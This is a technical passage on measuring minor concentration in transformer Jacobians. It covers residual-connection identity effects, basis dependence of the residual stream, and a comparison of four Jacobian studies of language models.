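Freedman recommended starting from the input, but a language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which can't change by small amounts. The derivatives therefore have to start at the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token. These vectors come from a fixed set, one per vocabulary entry, so the Jacobian describes the model's response to vectors that never occur. Individual embedding coordinates also have no obvious meaning, whereas each input to a digit classifier is a pixel.

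A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 · 1,001/2 = 500,500 token pairs in which the first token comes before the second or is the same token. The Jacobians for all other pairs are zero because a token can't influence earlier ones. A 32-block transformer has 528 layer pairs, so this prompt has about 264 million Jacobians that can be nonzero.

Each backward pass gives derivatives with respect to all earlier tokens at once. At a width of 4,096, it still takes 131,072 passes to cover one output position and 131 million to cover all 1,000.

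The Jacobian of one attention layer over the whole prompt is also difficult to store, because it has (1,000 · 4,096)², or about 17 trillion, entries. Jaca and colleagues avoided storing such a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose. After 50 rounds, they had the largest singular value but none of the entries needed to compute minors.

Nor can we study token pairs one at a time across several blocks. Information can go from token s to token u in one block and from u to t in the next, so the Jacobian for two blocks is a sum over every possible intermediate token:

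J_ts = Σᵤ J⁽²⁾_tu J⁽¹⁾_us, with u running from s to t

For the first and last tokens of the prompt, this sum has 1,000 terms, which can reinforce or cancel each other.

### The identity scores 0.5

A transformer block adds its result f(x) to its input x. At a single token, its Jacobian is

J = I + R

where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of f, the part that the block computes. The identity appears only when the input and output tokens are the same, so 499,500 of the 500,500 pairs don't contain it within a single block.

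By itself, the identity matrix looks highly concentrated. Each of its minors is 1 if it uses the same rows and columns, and 0 otherwise. The memory of Mamba-2 has the same pattern, so the order-2 Rényi score is exactly 0.5 here too, for any width and any minor size below the width. Here, however, this score affects the standard way of measuring a transformer block. The trained 32-neuron xor networks of Fernández and colleagues scored 0.38, 0.52 and 0.64 for sizes 1, 2 and 3. A block that leaves its input unchanged would score higher than those networks at size 1 and almost as high at size 2.

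The effect of adding R depends on its size. Suppose the width is 4,096 and R is independent Gaussian noise, so it has no structure. R's share is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, divided by the same quantity for J.

| R's share | Size-1 score of J |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.518 | 0.10 |
| 0.963 | 0.03 |

R alone scores 0.03 in every row. The differences in the table come entirely from the balance between the identity and R.

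The last two shares are measured. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed block Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. In Llama, R's share fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. Even if R were noise at every layer, the size-1 score would rise from 0.03 to 0.10 with depth.

Fernando and Guitchounts found the same kind of effect in their own measure, self-alignment, which is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a Jacobian amplifies most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. Self-alignment equals 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. After they subtracted the identity matrix, which the residual connection adds to the Jacobian, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer, so most of the apparent symmetry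 of the late layers came from the residual connection.

### Measuring with and without the identity

Comparing a network with an untrained copy, usually a good way to remove the effects of architecture, may not be enough here. Before training, OLMo's middle and late layers had self-alignments of 0.95 and 0.98, so their Jacobians were close to the identity. Training lowered these values to 0.65 and 0.86. The table suggests that if R's share grows as the block learns, the concentration of J will fall, even if R becomes more concentrated. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that training destroys KA geometry when it creates it.

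Subtracting the identity solves this problem, but it has to happen before computing the minors. For example, the minor of J that uses rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 3 is

(1 + r₁₁)r₂₃ − r₁₃r₂₁ = r₂₃ + (r₁₁r₂₃ − r₁₃r₂₁)

where the r's are entries of R. The expression in the last brackets is the corresponding minor of R. When R is small, the single entry r₂₃ is much larger, so the minor of J says almost nothing about the joint behavior of two coordinates.

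If every neuron that writes to a stream coordinate is flat, and attention writes nothing there, that coordinate's row in R is zero. The same row in J is not zero, because the residual connection still copies the old value. A row of J is zero only if the block exactly cancels the copied value. R is therefore the closer counterpart to the locally constant neurons in Kolmogorov's proof, while J shows whether the stream keeps or loses information.

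The same subtraction works across several blocks. The Jacobian of two consecutive blocks is (I + R₂)(I + R₁). Subtracting the identity leaves R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁, the Jacobian of what the two blocks add to the copied input.

### Which axes to use

Freedman and Mulligan justified the use of minors by pointing out that neurons give each layer a preferred basis. This is true of the hidden neurons in a transformer's MLP, because each has its own activation function, but not of the residual stream. Once we move the normalization layers' adjustable scale factors into the neighboring matrices, we can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the function the model computes. For a similar reason, Fernando and Guitchounts call the stream's coordinates "bookkeeping channels" rather than neurons.

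If the residual stream has no preferred axes, the score can take any value. Suppose a block reads one direction of the stream and writes to a perpendicular one. If both directions lie along coordinate axes, R has one nonzero entry and scores 1 at size 1. A rotation can spread both directions evenly over all 4,096 coordinates without changing any of the model's predictions. The entries of R then all have the same absolute value, and R scores 0.

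Training may nevertheless favor some axes. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the result of training can depend on the coordinate system even if the architecture doesn't. Fernando and Guitchounts provide some indirect evidence. They grouped stream coordinates whose activations were correlated and tested whether coordinates linked to several groups had a larger effect on the next layer. In OLMo, this was true in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 partway through, and 24 at the end. In Gemma, the effect was significant in the opposite direction in 13 of 42 layers and in the expected direction in only four. Individual coordinates therefore come to play different roles, but the effects were moderate, and the study did not check whether they disappear in rotated coordinates.

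A direct test would apply the same random rotation to R's input and output, then recompute its score. A large, consistent difference between the original and rotated scores would suggest that training had created preferred axes. Freedman and Mulligan's rotation ratio rotates only the output, so it isn't suitable for this test. Rotating only the output turns the identity into a random rotation matrix, whose largest entry is about 0.086 at a width of 4,096. The identity alone would therefore have a size-1 ratio of about 12, compared with 1.48 for their perfectly aligned example.

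The map from the residual stream into the MLP's hidden neurons avoids several of these problems. The MLP processes each token separately, so there are no token pairs. No residual connection runs from the stream to the hidden neurons, so there is no identity to subtract. In GPT-2-style models, the hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, which satisfies the theorem's width requirement. If we take the input just after the normalization, the Jacobian is D(x)A, as in the xor networks.

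Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, whose output is the product of two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, one of which first passes through an activation function. Jaca and colleagues give the derivative, in which each neuron's row combines two weight vectors with coefficients that depend on the input. The row still vanishes when the gate is strongly negative, so flat neurons remain possible. But each size-3 minor is now a sum of eight weight determinants instead of one determinant multiplied by three slopes, and researchers would have to recombine the eight for every input.

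Even here, only the rows of the Jacobian have a natural basis. The columns are residual stream coordinates, so rotating the stream changes the participation ratio, though rows of zeros stay zero. We could also replace all the minors for each group of neurons with one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, which doesn't depend on the stream's axes. We could then use a participation ratio over these numbers to check whether a few groups dominate, but not to find which inputs they respond to. Nobody appears to have tried this.

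### Learned features as axes

Sparse autoencoder features are another possible set of axes for the stream. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output. They trained both to reconstruct the activations, and to keep the Jacobian between the two sets of features sparse, they also penalized the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

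With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k features can be active at a time in these autoencoders, so with k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries with only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of these autoencoders took 72 minutes on the smallest model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

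In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those between ordinary autoencoder features, and the reconstructions were about as good. The penalty encourages sparsity in any model, but the Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in models with randomized weights. Farnik and colleagues also found that the map between features was close to linear, so its derivatives remain informative for changes that aren't tiny.

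The penalized quantity is the numerator of the size-1 participation ratio, so this seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring minor concentration in a language model. It doesn't show that minors are concentrated in the model's own coordinates, because the autoencoders were trained to find axes in which the entries would be sparse. Autoencoders trained from different seeds also share only some of their features, so the axes may not be reproducible. The features aren't perpendicular, so minors between them no longer measure ordinary volumes. Researchers also can't follow one fixed table of minors across inputs, because the set of active features changes from token to token.

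### Jacobians through singular values

Other studies of large models avoid choosing axes by using singular values and singular vectors. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares the Jacobians of different blocks in more than 30 language models. The paper leaves out the identity and tests whether the leading singular vectors of one block also fit another, an agreement it calls coupling.

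Blocks were coupled across layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. Coupling increased throughout training in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Average coupling explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across models, and was more strongly related to those scores than model size was. This doesn't show that coupling improves performance, because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

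For the comparison with benchmarks, Aubry and colleagues used only the last token's effect on itself, which reduces the half million token pairs to one per prompt and layer. They examined other token pairs separately and found that the strength of coupling varied. Using only the leading singular vectors simplified the comparison but left out weaker directions and any alignment with individual neurons.

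Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the work further by removing the context. They took the last token's activation from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and passed it through a separate copy of each block as if it were the only token. This gave them 1,000 exact Jacobians per layer, but only for one-token inputs. With one token, each attention head contributes only its fixed value matrix, apart from the effect of normalization. The MLP also receives a different input than in the original passage because attention no longer adds information from the other tokens. Different neurons may therefore be flat, which matters for KA geometry.

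The study's main result concerns the product of the block Jacobians from the first layer to the last. In Llama, this product had an effective rank of 6.7 out of a possible 4,096, so a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output along only about seven directions. In OLMo, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 to 42. So training could produce many near-zero minors unrelated to neurons, as in the long products of recurrent networks. The study also reports a "participation ratio", but computes it from singular values instead of minors.

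The self-alignment results are also limited because they come from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians. Averaging, which the Jacobian lens also uses, can hide rows that are zero for only some inputs.

The two studies seem to disagree about neighboring layers. Aubry and colleagues found that coupling was strongest between adjacent blocks. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the leading input directions of the next no more than random directions would. In Llama's late layers, each layer's own input and output directions largely coincide, so this low overlap leaves little room for neighboring layers to share directions. The results may both be correct, because one study left out the identity and kept the context, while the other kept the identity and left out the context.

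### Freezing the attention weights

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) differentiates the whole model over the whole prompt, but treats the attention weights, normalization factors and gates computed for that prompt as constants. The rest of the model is linear, and the derivative gives one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector, with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method worked on models from six families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

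These "detached" Jacobians had very few large singular values, and their leading directions often corresponded to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and output directions matched likely next words such as "most".

The frozen map shows how the model assembled one output, but not how that output would change if the prompt changed slightly. In the attention formula, freezing keeps a_ts V and drops the rank-one term. Only the factor a_ts then varies, so a single frozen head has the same participation ratio for every prompt and token pair.

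Freezing affects MLP neurons less. A strongly negative GELU neuron still has a row near zero, but the frozen factor differs from the true slope when the neuron's total input is closer to zero. At a total of about −0.75, for example, the slope is zero and the factor is 0.23. Frozen gated neurons are simpler than real ones because each row is again a fixed weight vector multiplied by one number. This would make the minors easier to compute, but they would be minors of the frozen map.

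The table compares the choices behind the four studies.

| Study | Identity | Tokens | Changing attention weights | What it analyzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | Left out | Selected pairs | Included | Leading singular vectors |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Included, then subtracted | One token without context | Absent | Singular values and eigenvalues |
| Golden | Included | All input tokens to one output | Frozen | Singular values and vectors |
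| Farnik and colleagues | Not involved | One token at a time | Not involved | Individual entries |

None of the four studies measured the concentration of minors larger than single entries, and singular values alone don't determine it. The matrices in Farnik and colleagues' study are small enough to compute every minor of size 2 or 3, since a 32-by-32 Jacobian has 246,016 of the first and about 25 million of the second. Computing them for both the trained and the randomized models would show whether training concentrates the larger minors more than the sparsity of the entries already does.
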